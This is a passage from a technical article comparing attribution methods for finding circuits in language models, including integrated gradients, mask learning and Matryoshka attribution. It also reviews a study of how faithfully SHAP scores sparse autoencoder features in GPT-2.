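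| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 backward | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 3,000 backward | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Ranking units by the effect of restoring each one alone did no better than a random order, which has a CPR of about 0.27, even though the benchmark itself works by restoring units. In the five-unit network, restoring c alone likewise has no effect, because d is still missing. Most units in a language model depend on others in this way, so the effect of restoring one unit to a fully altered run poorly predicts the effect of restoring a larger group.

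Gradient times activation and expected gradients take the same number of passes, but they measure slopes at different points. Gradient times activation takes every slope on the original prompt, while expected gradients takes each slope at one random point between the counterfactual prompt and the original, then averages over many prompts. This change raised CPR from 0.46 to 1.31, matching integrated gradients with ten steps per prompt. One random point per prompt is enough for an average over a task, but would be unreliable for a single prompt.

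The low averages often include complete failures on particular combinations of model and task. For indirect objects in Qwen, integrated gradients had a CPR of 0.25 with five steps, the same as a random order, and 1.37 with ten. A few misplaced units may cause such failures, since a circuit missing one essential block can recover nothing. *Matryoshka attribution* found that the weak gradient methods differed from the strong methods mainly on MLP blocks and largely matched them on attention heads.

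The versions of integrated gradients in the table are the variant of conductance that can leave credit unassigned, as in the earlier example with c and d. This made little difference on this benchmark, where the variant had a CPR of 0.82 with five steps and conductance had 0.83.

The comparison contains no sampled Shapley values, so it cannot show whether averaging over coalitions would justify its cost in these models.

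### Learning an order of units

Mask-learning methods choose units by training. They keep the network's weights fixed and train one number per unit, which sets how much of that unit to keep. Most add a penalty for keeping units. A larger penalty gives a smaller circuit, so examining circuits of many sizes takes many training runs.

*Matryoshka attribution* learns a single ordering of the units and uses it for every size. Each unit i has a score sᵢ, which starts at 0.

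1. Draw a budget k, the number of units to keep, at random between 1 and one less than the total.
2. Give each unit a weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the network on an original prompt, setting each unit to αᵢ times the activation it now computes plus 1 − αᵢ times its activation on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Calculate the loss, which is lower when the network prefers the original answer more strongly, and use its gradient to adjust the scores.

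A larger budget raises c, which raises every unit's weight. The circuits are nested, so any unit in a small circuit is also in every larger one. After training, the scores are needed only to sort the units.

In the five-unit network, a budget of 2 initially gives every unit a weight of 0.4. With zero as the reference, this is two-fifths of the way along the straight path used by integrated gradients. If training raises the scores of c and d to 5 and lowers the others to −5, the same budget gives c and d weights of about 0.99 and the other units about 0.01. The network is then close to the coalition that contains only c and d.

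The resemblance to integrated gradients at the start can be proved for plain gradient descent. On average, the first step changes each unit's score in proportion to its weighted integrated-gradients score minus the mean of those weighted scores over all units. The weight is α(1 − α), so slopes in the middle of the path count most. With budgets of 1 to 4 in the five-unit network, the weighted scores for a to e are 0.6, 0.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, close to the unweighted scores of 0.75, 0.25, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.

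Later steps depart from that path because the weights differ between units. This departure accounts for most of the improvement on the benchmark. A version without learning had a CPR of 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, whereas the full method reached 2.06 with 500 steps and 2.30 with 5,000.

When circuits are nested, one order of units may not be best at every size. In the five-unit network, the best single unit to keep is a, b or e, each worth 1 point, but the best pair is c and d, worth 3, so no order is best at both sizes. If we keep or remove units completely, the order c, d, e, a gives 0, 3, 4 and 5 points at budgets of 1 to 4, a total of 12. The order e, c, d, a gives 1, 1, 4 and 5, a total of 11. Starting with c and d is therefore better if every budget counts equally. If we weight budget k by 1/k, so that small circuits count more, the two orders tie.

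The compromise seems small in the benchmark's models. *Matryoshka attribution* trained two ordinary mask methods separately at several sizes, and the smaller circuits lay almost entirely inside the larger ones, with average overlaps of 97% and 90%. Combining those runs brought both methods within 0.21 CPR of the nested order on test data, but took about 50 times as much compute.

The nested method also takes much less compute than removing units one at a time. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 500 training steps are equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes, while the removals require at least 63,000. However, the nested method produces one order of units for a whole task and does not explain individual prompts. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.5 does not mean that a unit contributed 1.5 points.

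### What a score of 5.6 means

On the benchmark's official leaderboard, *Matryoshka attribution* ranks connections instead of units. It averages 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and leads by 46% to 343% depending on the combination. The leaderboard's test set is secret, so the method cannot have merely memorised the test prompts. On the public test set for units, the method beat every single-run baseline on all 12 combinations. Its average CPR barely changed across three training runs, though its CPR for Llama on the hard science questions was 2.99 in the first run and averaged 2.50 over the three.

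However, CPR can rise above 1 when circuits leave out parts of the model that work against the correct answer. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the correct answer, on average, 5.6 times as strongly as the intact model does.

Changing the training loss shows how much of the lead comes from this effect. On ten combinations of model and task, CPR was 1.67 when the method was trained to maximise the logit difference and 0.98 when it was trained to match the intact model's output. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases, so the two versions were equally good at finding small circuits that give the right answer.

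The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. The next table shows averages on eight grammar and arithmetic tasks for single MLP neurons in Llama, scored separately at each token.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |

Integrated gradients ranks last by CPR and first by compactness. It again had the higher compactness for connections in the original benchmark, at 0.93 against 0.83. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised the nested method's compactness to 0.62 for neurons and 0.92 for connections, but lowered its CPR. The large lead on the leaderboard therefore holds for the quantity the leaderboard measures, but not for finding the smallest circuit that answers correctly.

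The results also depend on how the test ablates units. When the experiment replaced activations with zero instead of counterfactual values, expected gradients lost much of its advantage, and AttnLRP beat it by a wide margin. When the test removed the top units instead of keeping them, orders trained for removal beat those trained for keeping units.

Even strong methods can disagree about an individual unit. The nested method, AttnLRP and the ordinary mask methods all gave a high rank to one attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2, which belongs to the published circuit for indirect objects. Integrated gradients, expected gradients and single interventions ranked the same head among the lowest. Redundancy could explain why single interventions ranked it low, but the disagreement alone does not show which ranking is right.

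### When methods agree with one another

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether agreement between several methods should reassure a researcher who has no known answer to check them against. Their units were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

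They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the features at the last token whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and classified 76% of validation reviews correctly. The other, which had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and used only 116 of the features, classified 74% correctly. They then attributed the probes' outputs to the features.

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input reduce to the same formula for a linear probe, so their perfect agreement there only confirms that the code works. For the ReLU probe, the rank correlation of score sizes was 0.80 between the two gradient methods, 0.62 between SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input.

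To measure causal effects, the researchers changed one feature at a time, converted the features back into GPT-2's activations and let the model continue. They then measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". When they increased each of the 116 features at the last token, the size of the effect correlated at only 0.28 with the size of SHAP's score for the ReLU probe. The correlation was also 0.28 for integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the effects, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03.

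The result supports their warning that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that the methods are inaccurate, because the scores explain a probe's output while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's output. A probe can use information that the model's later layers ignore. SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe, so errors in attributing the probe's output cannot explain why the sizes of those values correlated at only 0.26 with the effects. A direct test would attribute GPT-2's logit difference to the features, or measure how the interventions change the probe's output.

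Averaging can also make a feature's SHAP values cancel out. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews, using 100 other reviews from the same dataset as references. Suppose a feature has weight 2 in the linear probe and is 1 in half of the reviews and 0 in the rest. With its mean of 0.5 as the reference, its SHAP value is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, so the average is 0. In a real sample, the average is slightly above or below 0 largely by chance, so its sign is weak evidence of what the feature does. The linear probe's weights do not have this problem, and they correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

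Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three took their references from the same 100 reviews, so they shared the same sampling errors. The version of SHAP used for the ReLU probe applies DeepLIFT's rule to each reference and averages the results. With one layer of ReLUs, that rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients for the same reference. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore differ here mainly because SHAP uses the 100 references separately, while integrated gradients uses their mean.

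### Inactive features and edited sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores for a single sentence (local) with the averaged scores (global). For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, then set each feature to zero in turn. The table shows the mean correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects.

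| Probe | Features | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| ReLU | All candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| ReLU | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Among active features, local scores have no advantage over global scores, and for the ReLU probe the global scores do clearly better. Local scores seem far better only when the comparison includes inactive features. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero, and many features with large global scores are inactive in any given sentence. Local scores depend on the sentence's activations, so they partly reflect which features are active. The same confound can arise with inactive ReLU neurons.

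Among active features, local scores still predicted the direction of an effect better than global scores did, but their correlations were weak (0.14 and 0.09). Most of the gap comes from the global scores' negative correlations (−0.31 and −0.44), which the averaging problem may explain.

In a final test, they edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change in sentiment, either deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful". GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. They then checked whether the features whose activations had changed scored higher than randomly chosen features. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

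| Edit | Local SHAP | Global SHAP | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deletion | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. But the global scores show the same asymmetry even though they do not depend on the sentence. For these scores, the difference must come from which features the two edits changed.

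The position of the edit is a likely reason. The added clause always comes at the end, next to the token where the probe reads the features, and has nearly the same wording every time, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. Inserting and deleting the same word at the same position would separate the effect of the edit's direction from that of its position.
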